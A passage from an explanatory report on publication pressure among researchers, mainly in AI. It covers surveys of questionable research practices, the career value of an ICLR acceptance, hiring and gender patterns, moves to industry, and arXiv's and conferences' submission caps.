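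People are less likely to admit to making up data (fabrication) or manipulating them (falsification), so for these two questions the survey used a method called randomised response. In a typical version, each respondent rolls a die in private. A one means "answer yes", a six means "answer no", and any other number means "tell the truth". Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is a confession, but researchers can still estimate the total, because

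share answering yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share.

If 4.3% of people had fabricated data, about 19.5% would answer yes. Protecting respondents' privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With 6,813 respondents and these odds, the 95% interval around 4.3% would run from 2.9% to 5.7%, compared with 3.8% to 4.8% for a direct question.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of Dutch researchers had fabricated data, with an interval of 2.9% to 5.7%. They estimated that 4.2% had engaged in falsification and 8.3% had done at least one of the two. According to *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, three meta-analyses of earlier surveys found that 2% to 3% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Dutch figures may be higher because the method made it safer to confess rather than because Dutch researchers behave worse.

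The survey also measured publication pressure with statements that respondents rated from 1 to 7. A researcher whose score was one standard deviation higher had 1.22 times the odds of frequently engaging in a questionable practice (95% interval 1.14 to 1.30), after adjustment for field, rank, gender and other factors. Compared with the average of 51%, that is about 56%. Of all the factors in the survey, publication pressure had the strongest link with these practices. For fabrication and falsification the odds ratio was 1.09, but the interval of 0.75 to 1.59 is too wide to tell whether pressure matters there.

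The people who felt the most pressure were not the ones who admitted to the most questionable practices:

| | Doctoral candidates and junior researchers | Postdocs and assistant professors | Associate and full professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication pressure (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Frequently said too little about a study's flaws | 21.2% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| Frequently cited selectively | 20.0% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
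| Frequently did at least one of the 11 | 52.5% | 52.3% | 48.9% |

Doctoral candidates felt about as much pressure as professors but were twice as likely to cite selectively. Gopalakrishna and colleagues suggest that inexperience and poor supervision may explain part of the difference. Their data give this some support, since 17% of the professors admitted to frequently supervising junior colleagues inadequately.

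### Later surveys

Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 across Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria. They excluded doctoral students because they wanted respondents with recent publications. Nine in ten admitted to at least one questionable practice in recent papers, and 44% of those in Denmark admitted to salami slicing.

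Schneider and colleagues argue that such figures sound worse than they are, because a person who did something once counts the same as a person who always does it. So they also asked how often people did each thing. Of the Danish respondents, 64% admitted to citing their own work too much, but an estimated 26% of their recent papers were affected. Across all the practices, the estimated share of papers affected was about a third of the share of people who admitted to the practice.

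Of the factors associated with more questionable practices, perceived pressure was again the strongest, but its effect was small. Among Danish researchers who use statistical significance tests, the average frequency of questionable practices was 12.9%, and it was 1.6 percentage points higher with each standard deviation increase in pressure. It was 1.7 points lower in research groups that paid more attention to good practice and 2.4 points lower among researchers with longer experience.

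*Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026) surveyed 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe and the United States, and also found a modest link between publication pressure and questionable research practices. The coefficient was 0.12, compared with 0.11 for wanting fame and esteem. Commitment to scepticism, one of the traditional norms of science, was linked to fewer questionable practices (−0.15). People who cared a lot about career growth did not report more questionable practices than others.

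In Portugal, researchers who published more also admitted to more of these practices. Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026), in *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, asked 1,573 researchers about 12 practices. They estimated that someone with more than 20 papers in the past five years admitted to about 0.9 more practices than a similar person with five or fewer. Younger researchers also admitted to more. But paper counts, age, gender, seniority and field together explained only 3% of the variation between people. Part of the link may also reflect opportunity, because someone who writes 30 papers has more chances to cite something unread than someone who writes three.

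### Cause or excuse

About four in five of the researchers who received the Dutch, Portuguese and Brooker surveys didn't complete them, and neither did 96% of those in Schneider and colleagues' four comparison countries. Those who answer may care more about integrity than the rest, or may have less to hide. If 30% of the Dutch non-respondents frequently engaged in a questionable practice, the figure for everyone surveyed would be about 35%, and if 70% did, it would be about 66%. The "half of researchers" figure therefore applies only to those who replied. Brooker's sample was even more selective, since everyone in it had already volunteered for further research after an earlier survey.

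The link between pressure and questionable practices probably depends less on who replied, but all four surveys questioned people at only one point in time, which makes the cause hard to establish. Pressure may lead people to cut corners. Struggling researchers may both feel more pressure and do sloppier work. Or people who have cut corners may cite "publish or perish" afterwards as a respectable reason. Schneider and colleagues call the systemic explanation "very convenient" because it takes the focus off a person's own responsibility.

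There is some evidence that publication pressure is not only an excuse. Surveys by Gopalakrishna and colleagues and by Brooker also covered pressure to win funding, and neither found a clear link between that pressure and questionable practices. Researchers looking for an excuse could have blamed grants as easily as papers. The results are also mild evidence against the idea that grant-income targets make people careless, although neither survey covered targets specifically.

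Respondents also judge others more harshly than themselves. In Schneider and colleagues' survey, they thought that questionable practices were, on average, 3.9 times as common in their field's literature as in their own papers. Some of that gap must be error, since people much like the respondents wrote that literature. Respondents may be underreporting their own questionable practices or overestimating other people's.

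None of these surveys used the better design of questioning the same people before and after their circumstances changed, for example when they got tenure or their university dropped a paper requirement.

### Machine learning and software engineering

Machine learning seems to have no survey that asks researchers to admit to questionable practices. A well-known survey in psychology asked more than 2,000 psychologists to do so, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) pointed out that a similar one would be easy to run in machine learning. Five years later there is still no good estimate of how many AI researchers report only their best run.

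The largest recent survey of the field, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025), is about open reviewing, not quantity targets. In open reviewing, a conference publishes its reviews and sometimes the rejected papers too, as ICLR does. The questionnaire went to people involved in ICLR 2025 and received 2,385 complete responses, about 40% of them from doctoral students.

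About 30% of respondents sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. Of the 411 who explained why, 235 feared that the next reviewers would see the earlier rejection and hold it against the paper. About 72% thought that publishing rejected papers could deter people from submitting junk written by AI, but only 27% wanted conferences to publish them all. An author who expects to submit a paper elsewhere has good reason to keep its rejection private, however good the paper is.

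Interviews with very few researchers suggest how the pressure works. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three of the language-processing researchers interviewed said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in privacy felt no such pressure. One of the three language-processing researchers looked for areas that popular benchmarks cover badly instead of competing on crowded ones, so the pressure does not always lead to imitation.

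Area chairs interviewed for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) said that authors need the paper for their careers and fight hard for it, while reviewers gain little from discussing it and some never answer the authors' replies. Liu and colleagues' model depends on a similar imbalance, in which careful reviewing takes time and brings reviewers no reward.

Software engineering, a neighbouring field that also publishes mainly at conferences, has more direct evidence. In 2025, 280 people completed a survey that Storey and van der Hoek ran ahead of ICSE, the field's main conference. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (Shaw, Maher and Webster, 2026) reports that over half said some aspect of publication was not working well. Their complaints included too much reviewing and an emphasis on quantity over quality. Over 40% named reviewing or publishing as their greatest source of stress, and over 40%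 would choose some aspect of publication if they could change one thing.

The result is more convincing because the questions were open and people raised publishing unprompted. But the survey asked what caused the most stress, not how much stress people felt, so a contented professor who finds reviewing a nuisance would count the same as a student close to burnout. *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* (2026) notes that respondents were mainly tenured academics in Europe, most with more than 11 years' experience. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how junior researchers feel.

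In *The Competence Crisis*, Wessel, Feitosa and Kochanthara (2026) read the open answers and found that supervising students was many respondents' main source of joy, and that the same people feared for those students' future. Some feared that AI tools would erode skills or flood the field with weak papers. One respondent wrote that "increasingly, acceptance is a lottery". Others praised a welcoming community, and several found its reviewing more constructive than that in AI or security.

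Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 reviewers, only four of whom were doctoral students. Two thirds had a high or very high reviewing load, and 110 named workload as a main obstacle to writing better reviews. While 103 rated the reviews they wrote as high or very high quality, only 29 rated the reviews they received that highly. Bogner and Verdecchia suggest that an unusually diligent sample could explain some of this gap. Flattering self-assessment probably explains some of the rest.

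### Ninety doctoral students

The software engineering surveys included few doctoral students, and the machine learning survey that included many was about open reviewing. Horta and Li interviewed 90 doctoral students from mainland China, in many disciplines, about the pressure to publish. The students attended eight mainland universities and one each in Hong Kong and Macau. Most believed their publication record would decide whether they could have an academic career and at what kind of university. They had already chosen their university and supervisor, so publishing was the one thing they could still do to improve their chances. About 30% had set publishing goals before starting the doctorate.

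This led students to pick "hot" topics that would be easy to publish and avoid areas where publishing was harder. One claimed to know "what excellent research should be" but said "I won't do it", since it would be hard to survive by those standards. That student is closer to the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who sees which task pays and does that one, than to the honest laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, which never change their methods to get ahead.

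It also led many to see teaching as a distraction, sometimes with their supervisor's encouragement, and supervisors as a means of getting published. Twenty-two implicitly blamed their supervisor for a weak record. Almost two thirds felt pressure because other students had overtaken them in publications, and some worked themselves to exhaustion to catch up.

Almost none of the students had started a collaboration with another student. Some attributed this to Chinese universities' emphasis on first authorship in hiring, since a paper has only one first author. Students have an incentive to collaborate where every co-author gets full credit, so the way credit is assigned can matter as much as the pressure to publish.

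Horta and Li found no substantial differences between universities or disciplines, except that science and engineering students set on an academic career gave publishing even higher priority. This consistency makes the account more credible, but all 90 students were heading for the same job market, so there is no group under less pressure to compare them with. Interviews like these can show how a target changes someone's choices, but not how many AI students elsewhere make the same choices.

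### Reddit threads and mental health

The best-known figure about the mood of AI researchers comes from Reddit. In their critique of AI conferences, Chen and colleagues collected 405 conference threads from 2022 to 2025 on r/MachineLearning, a large forum, and found that over 71% were negative. Of those, 34.6% contained words such as "anxiety", "burnout" or "stress". That is about 100 threads, or a quarter of the total, though the paper's abstract rounds the 34.6% to 35% and presents it as if it applied to all the discussion.

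These figures can't measure the mental health of the field, mainly because of who posts and when. Conference threads often appear when reviews or decisions come out, and NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submitted papers, so most of the news people are discussing is bad. People with a grievance are also more likely to write. If 10% of researchers were in distress and were ten times as likely to post as everyone else, they would make up 53% of the people posting.

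The measurement is rough too. Chen and colleagues used VADER, a program that scores text by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative terms, so it can count technical words like "loss" and "error" as negative. Someone who feels anxious while waiting for reviews is not necessarily unwell, and one user can post in dozens of threads, so a count of threads is not a count of people. Chen and colleagues name two categories, "Negative" and "Mixed/Neutral", but no positive one. One of the "key quotes" in their list of example threads, "collective frustrations (inferred)", is not a quote from any post.

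The analysis has no comparison with threads on other topics. If threads about graphics cards or job interviews on the same forum were 60% negative, the 71% would look unremarkable. The analysis is still good evidence that many people complain about AI conferences, and it includes some of their reasons.

Surveys in other sciences have asked students about their mental health. *Data-Driven by Design* (2026) cites a study by Evans and others in which over 80% of master's and doctoral students in science and engineering reported moderate to severe stress, and over 70% reported moderate to severe burnout. It also cites Rydberg, who found rates of anxiety and depression among physics and astronomy graduate students five to seven times those of the general population. These figures come from people who chose to answer, and students have burdens unrelated to paper counts, such as coursework and teaching.

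*Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (2026) reports the views of junior researchers in that field. Most wanted to stay in academia, but only 45% rated their chances of a permanent post as okay or better. They thought more job security and less need to relocate would do most for their well-being. A department would not provide either by asking for fewer papers, because there would be just as many candidates for each permanent post.

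## What publication records do to junior researchers' careers

Doctoral students compete for few permanent posts, so they would have reason to publish even without a target. Many universities and some employers set one anyway, in writing or by custom.

### Written and unwritten requirements

*A Conference, A Journal, AI, and I*, a post on the student blog of Science Tokyo, a Japanese university, describes an AI doctoral student's efforts to get the two publications needed to graduate in September 2026. One journal rejected the research after about six months, and CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, rejected a short version. A second journal accepted an extended version after two rounds with seven reviewers. One reviewer opposed publication partly because the text looked AI-written, although the student had deliberately avoided using AI. The student was then waiting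 for another conference to decide on the second publication.

The customary requirement for a doctorate at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands is four first-author papers. In the column *The four paper rule*, Pfeifer, an engineering doctoral student there, reports finding no such requirement in the doctoral regulations. Students who fall short when their contracts end often continue the doctorate, sometimes without pay, and Pfeifer worries about those whose visas run out. Friends at other Dutch universities told Pfeifer that they needed fewer papers, or that their departments put more weight on teaching. Nobody has to justify an unwritten rule like this, and students can't easily appeal against it.

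Competition starts before the doctorate. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers North American departments that award doctorates in computing. Its latest admissions figures, in *Doctoral Programs*, show 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers, or about eight applications per offer. The true ratio is probably higher, because more departments reported offers than applications. Individual applicants have better odds than this suggests, since most apply to several departments. An applicant with a paper presumably stands out, which helps to explain why students pay companies like Algoverse for help getting one. The survey doesn't record what successful applicants had published, so it can't show how much a paper helps.

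Companies also look at publications when hiring. Miserocchi and colleagues reproduce advertisements for research scientists at Amazon and Google that list publication records as a preferred qualification. In July 2023 the chip company Nvidia asked applicants for a research post to have at least eight papers at prominent conferences such as ICML. After academics objected, Nvidia apologised, called the requirement an "error" and said it did not want to sacrifice quality for quantity, according to the Indian newspaper The Hindu. A technologist at Accenture told the newspaper that a paper takes 10 to 12 months of work. At that rate, eight papers written one after another would take about seven or eight years, longer than most doctorates. In practice, people reach such totals by co-authoring papers and running projects in parallel, so the requirement would have favoured applicants from large groups.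 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the requirement "obviously silly, especially for a non-academic job".

### The argument against compulsory papers

Yeung, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Forcing PhD students to publish is bad for science* that a doctorate should develop a student's understanding and scientific judgement, which published papers record only incompletely. In Yeung's view, a publication requirement encourages students to see experiments as a way to get papers rather than to learn something. Yeung adds that academics can't consistently complain about being judged by their paper counts while judging students the same way.

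Yeung's most serious charge is that compulsory publication encourages cheating. Students can't control how their data turn out or what reviewers think, so a programme that requires papers commits them to something they may be unable to deliver. Yeung cites the statistician Andrew Gelman's "Armstrong principle", which holds that people pushed to promise more than they can deliver have a motive to cheat. If a programme requires two papers and a student has finished three, each with an independent 60% chance of acceptance before the funding ends, the student has about a 35% chance of missing the requirement, however honest and capable they are.

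Yeung offers no data showing that students with a publication requirement cheat more or make more mistakes. If expectations at Dutch universities differ as much as Pfeifer's friends say, researchers could compare the errors in theses from departments there that expect four papers with those from departments that expect one or two.

Publishing does benefit students. Pfeifer accepts that peer review can sharpen a student's thinking and improve the work. Peer review also provides an opinion from outside the department, though external thesis examiners can do the same without counting papers. Yeung doesn't object to encouraging students to publish when their ideas are ready, and concedes that supervisors would harm their students by ignoring employers' criteria. When hiring, Yeung sets candidates tasks, such as reviewing a manuscript or doing a programming exercise, and reads their thesis chapters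 and preprints as well as their published papers.

### How much an ICLR acceptance is worth

If employers reward papers heavily, students will feel pressure to publish even in departments that don't require it. Miserocchi and colleagues measured the reward for a paper at ICLR, which has made its submissions, reviews and decisions public since 2017, including those for rejected papers. They matched authors to online professional profiles and checked whether people who submitted to ICLR for the first time later worked at one of six "top firms": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They excluded anyone who was already at one of these firms in the year before the conference.

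The pool contained 17,789 people, of whom 5,826 had a paper accepted and 11,963 had one rejected. The main estimates cover only people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, probably about 5,700 of them, since the estimates use 50,994 yearly records at nine years per person.

Accepted authors had usually written better papers, so simply comparing them with rejected authors would be misleading. Their most common reviewer score averaged 6.3 out of 10, against 4.0 for rejected authors. But papers with an average score between about 5 and 6.5 could be accepted or rejected, so some rejected authors had papers much like the accepted ones. Miserocchi and colleagues gave those rejected authors more weight.

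Miserocchi and colleagues first estimated each author's probability of acceptance, p, from the reviewers' scores, the number of co-authors, and the author's age, gender, education, publications and earlier jobs. They then counted each rejected author as p / (1 − p) people. Of 100 authors with an 80% chance of acceptance, about 80 get in and 20 do not, so each of the 20 counts as four people to make the groups equal in size. Of 100 authors with a 20% chance, about 20 get in and 80 do not, so each of the 80 counts as a quarter of a person. The researchers chose the probabilities so that the weighted rejected group matched the accepted group's average on every trait included. They then compared how the two groups' employment changed after the conference.

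This method assumes that authors who matched on the measured traits would have had similar careers if ICLR had made the same decision on their papers. The assumption can't be tested directly. The two weighted groups worked at top firms at the same rate in the three years before the conference, but this is weak support because the weights used those same years of job history. The accepted papers also still scored slightly higher, by 0.38 points on average. If employers would have noticed the better papers anyway, for example as preprints, the study overstates the value of acceptance. But rejected authors could submit the same paper to another top conference a few months later, so the study may understate the difference between having a top publication and having none.

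With the weights applied, acceptance raised the probability of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The table shows the average effect over the three years, grouped by what authors were doing before they submitted. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Before submitting | Increase in probability of working at a top firm (percentage points) | 95% interval |
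|---|---|---|
| All authors | 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.2 |
| Students and postdocs | 5.7 | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Employees of other companies | 4.2 | −1.6 to 9.9 |
| Other university staff | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 |

For students and postdocs, acceptance's effect on their chance of working at a top firm grew to 9.4 percentage points by the third year. The intervals for this group and others overlap, so the evidence that students and postdocs gain the most is weaker than the evidence that acceptance helps.

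Without the weights, the average effect was 2.4 points, about half the rate at which rejected authors moved to top firms. A third method, which paired each accepted author with one similar rejected author, gave results similar in size to the weighted ones but noisier. Miserocchi and colleagues also checked whether accepted authors were more likely to update their online profiles. This probably doesn't explain the result, because accepted authors were no more likely than rejected authors to report a full-time job.

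Some of the benefit may come from attending the conference. Companies pay ICLR between $5,000 and $100,000 for booths and other publicity, and often hold recruiting events there. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. The study found no such effect for companies that had sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after, which suggests that meeting recruiters helps a little. But most of the gain came from moves to the largest firms, which sponsor ICLR almost every year, so this comparison can't separate the effect of meeting their recruiters from the effect of having a paper on a CV.

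### Rewards for the first paper and the eighth

These results help explain why students feel under pressure. They don't show that the pressure makes papers worse, because the study measured what happened to authors after the decision, not how carefully they had worked before it. A large reward for one acceptance could even encourage care. At the acceptance rates simulated for ICLR 2027, an author who needs only one acceptance usually does best by polishing a single paper. A requirement of four or eight papers gives more reason to write quickly.

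Miserocchi and colleagues found some evidence that employers keep rewarding additional papers, in data on a larger group of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Among doctoral graduates, each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at a top firm, an increase of 9% over the average. Unlike the ICLR estimates, this is only a correlation, since keen and able students may both write more papers and prefer these firms. The calculation also assumes that every paper adds the same amount, so it can't show whether an eighth paper is worth as much as a first.

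In one study, AI papers did not predict a first job on the tenure track, but papers in other areas of computer science did. Universities may still value AI papers highly, and the result may reflect graduates with AI papers choosing companies instead. The study has no data on the job offers people turned down, so it can't separate what universities want from what candidates want.

### What counts in faculty hiring

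Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, studied hiring from the universities' side. They took 2,659 computer science professors hired by North American departments between 1970 and 2011 and simulated which candidate would get which job each year. They added facts about the candidates or the jobs to the simulation one at a time to see which made it best match the real appointments.

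The most useful predictor in the model was the difference in prestige between the university where a person earned their doctorate and the one that hired them. Only about 12% of people got their first faculty job at a more prestigious university than the one where they trained. The second most useful was the number of papers, adjusted for what was normal in each subfield. Postdoctoral experience added very little once the model included papers, which suggests that a postdoc helped mainly by giving people time to publish.

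Way and colleagues counted workshop papers the same as conference papers and did not include citations, so their results can't show whether hiring committees preferred many papers or a few influential ones. There seems to be no study of AI hiring that separates the two. Everyone in the data also had a faculty job. The study therefore shows that people with longer publication lists tended to have jobs at better-ranked departments, but not how many papers it took to get a job at all. The data end in 2011, before companies began competing for AI researchers on today's scale.

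### Different outcomes for women and men

In the ICLR study, acceptance affected women's and men's careers differently. Among students and postdocs, women whose first submission was accepted were 4 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track job in the year of the conference, and 7 points more likely over the following two years. They had no lasting advantage in getting into top firms. For men, acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 9.4 points after three years but did not help them get tenure-track jobs.

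Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities may have been trying to hire more women. Women may also have preferred academic jobs, or companies may have valued women's papers less. Job histories can't distinguish between these explanations. The result comes from only 728 women, about a third of whom had a paper accepted, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The same pattern appeared in the unweighted analysis.

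*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publications to confidential US census data on the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Women's share of AI researchers grew from 16% to 29% in academia, but only from 19% to 23% in industry. If publications lead men towards higher-paid company jobs and women towards universities, equal success at conferences could still widen the pay gap between them.

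In Way and colleagues' model, women also seem to have needed about one more paper than similar men, or roughly 10% more, to get an equally good faculty job. But adding gender did not make the model significantly more accurate, so this is weak evidence of bias in the hiring decision itself. Among people hired after 2002, men had published more than women by the time they were hired. Way and colleagues doubt that talent or effort explains this, and suggest unequal access to mentoring and resources, among other causes. If they are right, a committee that counts men's and women's papers equally would still pass on earlier disadvantages.

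### From universities to companies

In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, 61% of computer science doctoral graduates who finished in 2005 worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of those who finished in 2020. The share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at the six top firms rose from 5% to 11%. The number of graduates grew, so the falling shares don't necessarily mean that fewer people became academics. The shift towards top firms was, if anything, slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 highest-ranked departments, so it wasn't mainly weaker students who left.

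Akcigit and colleagues found that academics under 40 accounted for most of the increase in departures to industry. About 4.4% of these younger AI researchers left in 2010, and 6.6% in 2021. At the 2021 rate, about 29% would leave within five years, though some would come back, as about 30% of leavers did. Researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities.

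Higher pay is an obvious reason to move to a company, and publications help researchers get the jobs. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of the OpenAlex database, finds that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to move. This complicates the fear that publish-or-perish selection fills universities with people who publish quickly. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the laboratories that publish most pass on their habits by training successors. In AI, many of the people with the strongest records take company jobs instead, where they train fewer doctoral students. Universities may therefore lose productive researchers who are careful as well as those who are careless, and the studies of job moves don't distinguish between them.

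Researchers who leave academia for companies also publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after the move, AI researchers in companies published about 64% fewer papers than they would have if they had followed the path of similar researchers who moved between universities. They also produced more than six times as many patents, from a low base. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined top firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the firms had reduced their AI papers by 46% and their other computer science papers by 65%, relative to the tenure-track group. Because the two studies used different records and comparison groups, the drop is unlikely to result from the data or method of either one alone.

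Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the world loses about 1,050 published AI papers a year because people choose these firms over tenure-track jobs. That is about 5% of the 21,400 AI papers that Chen and colleagues counted for 2024. The estimate would be too high if people published unusually fast just before moving to attract the firms, and too low if people whose output was rising quickly would have kept increasing it in academia. Many of those who left probably kept doing research that their employers did not publish.

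The evidence is mixed on the quality of the papers that researchers still publish after moving to industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that their papers become less novel and have less impact. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at top firms became more likely to write AI papers among the most cited tenth, but less likely to write such papers in other areas. Their paper also cites an earlier study in which citations rose only temporarily after a move, which may explain part of the disagreement.

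These career records miss some of the people publication targets could hurt most. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher only after a first paper, and Way and colleagues studied people who had become professors. Students who leave a doctorate without publishing don't appear in any of these studies, unless they were among the rejected ICLR authors.

### The job market in 2026

Few people with a computing doctorate end up unemployed. The Computing Research Association's latest survey has first-job information for 1,515 of the 2,093 people who received doctorates from American departments in 2024–25. Of these, about 62% went into industry, 32% went into academia, and 0.7% were unemployed. Even if 5% of those with unknown outcomes were unemployed, the overall rate would be about 2%. By comparison, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth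 and Forster, 2026) reports a jobless rate of about 7.1% among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering, whatever their degree.

Projected starting salaries have fallen, however. Employers projected an average starting salary of $121,667 for new computer science doctorates in the United States in 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*). That was 4.2% less than in 2025, after a 9.2% fall the year before, so the 2024 figure was about $140,000. Departments that have answered the Association's survey every year awarded 51% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2020, and AI and machine learning were the most common specialties. More graduates competing for jobs would tend to lower pay, but neither source separates AI from the rest of computing, and demand for AI specialists may be stronger.

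For most AI doctoral students, a publication record probably affects which job they get more than whether they get one. Of those who graduated in 2020, about 26% were at a top firm or in a tenure-track job three years later. Most of the others were at smaller companies or in temporary academic posts, and many may have wanted those jobs.

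## Submission limits, fees and other ways of judging researchers

Conferences and repositories have started to limit how many papers people can submit, and some funders and universities are trying to give less weight to long publication lists. Each new rule is a rough test of what happens when the incentive to publish changes, but almost none had a comparison group.

### arXiv's monthly cap

AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, where volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter, in every subject, to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons. Submissions reached 40,363 in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators had always restrained the occasional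 person who submitted far too much, but AI tools had made it unclear how much was too much. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. But the cap should be judged against the number of papers arXiv would have received without it, and any estimate of that number depends on assumptions.

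| Assumption about October without the cap | Expected submissions | Actual number compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the average rate of the past two years | 41,500 | 1.5% higher |
| Growth at the average rate since March 2026, when arXiv first passed 30,000 | 42,400 | 0.6% lower |
| The same jump from September to October as in 2024 | 47,000 | 10% lower |

The last row uses arXiv's total of about 24,000 for October 2024. October tends to be busy, partly because authors post papers they have just sent to ICLR, so a seasonal comparison makes sense. But this one relies on only one year, which came before the recent surge. The cap may therefore have prevented several thousand submissions or none.

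There is also no unaffected group to compare with, because arXiv applied the cap to every subject on the same day. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that journal submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 81% at the smallest journals and by 20% at the largest. With submissions growing elsewhere, even a flat total at arXiv could mean that the cap had an effect.

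The cap is also easy to avoid because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five colleagues who write everything together can still post ten papers a month, while someone working alone can post two. The cap may still serve arXiv's purpose if the worst offenders work alone. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) in 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors submit many weak papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

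Avasthi (2026), a biologist who campaigns for preprints, argues that arXiv should have targeted those authors. Avasthi says the cap restricts people who did nothing wrong, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count toward the cap, so an author whose paper is wrongly rejected loses one of that month's two submissions. These problems are real but mostly small, because a co-author can submit the third paper or the author can wait a few weeks. Avasthi proposes instead that software check whether statistics match the deposited data and whether authors can show code and records of their work. Such checks would target poor papers directly, but arXiv would have to build the software first.

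arXiv could learn more from its own records than from the monthly totals. If submitters who used to post three or more papers a month now post fewer, and their co-authors don't post correspondingly more, the cap is working. Support tickets and rejection rates would show whether moderators have less to do.

### Survey papers, endorsements and suspensions

The cap followed three other restrictions within a year. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science survey and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv blamed a flood of papers that language models had made easy to write.

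Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, tested that reasoning. They used a language model to sort arXiv papers into reviews (including surveys and position papers) and other research, then estimated the share of each group that AI had written. One of their two methods measures how often certain adjectives appear, corrected for false positives using papers from before ChatGPT. In computer science, AI had written about 21% of the reviews and 14% of the other papers. But reviews are far less common, so the rule could affect only about one in seven AI-written papers, and for each one it also restricted nearly four human-written reviews.

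The rule also burdens some fields more than others. Reviews made up 49% of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, but only 2.4% in computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak show that the type of paper arXiv targeted had a somewhat higher rate of AI writing, but that the rule didn't cover most AI-written papers. Their main test used only titles and abstracts, and an AI-written abstract doesn't make a paper bad. The rule applied only to computer science, so a study of its effects could use physics or mathematics as a comparison group, but no one seems to have published one.

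Since January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a recognised institution was enough. Doctoral students can usually ask a supervisor, but independent researchers may not know anyone suitable. The requirement also makes it harder to evade the later per-account cap by opening several accounts.

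Then in May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Some authors must then get their work through peer review before arXiv will take it, typically for three papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. A student could lose a year of posting preprints because a colleague pasted in unchecked references, though it is reasonable to expect authors to read their own papers.

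Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Xu and colleagues measured how often AI and security papers from 2020 to 2024 contained false references. If the rate were the same across arXiv, about 360 papers a month would contain at least one, and moderators would have to work out which references came from an AI model and which from a faulty database.

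### Caps on authors at conferences

Several AI conferences limit the number of submissions per author. CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, set the limit at 25 in 2025, and KDD, a data-mining conference, allows seven. A limit of 25 does little to reduce total submissions, because very few authors submit more than 25 papers to one conference.

Unlike arXiv, these conferences count a paper toward every author's limit, which closes the loophole but means that researchers can lose papers because a coauthor submitted too many. If a professor is on 28 submissions and the limit is 25, the conference might reject the three latest without review. One could belong to a postdoc with eight submissions and another to a doctoral student with no others.

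| | Submissions | Rejected because of the cap | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Postdoc | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Doctoral student | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If reviewers accept a quarter of papers, the professor's expected number of acceptances falls from 7 to 6.25. The student's chance of an acceptance falls from 25% to zero, although the student broke no rule and may not have known about the professor's other 27 papers. The student can't fix this by removing the professor from the paper if the conference, like ICLR, allows no changes to the author list after the full-paper deadline. Removing a professor who had contributed would also be dishonest.

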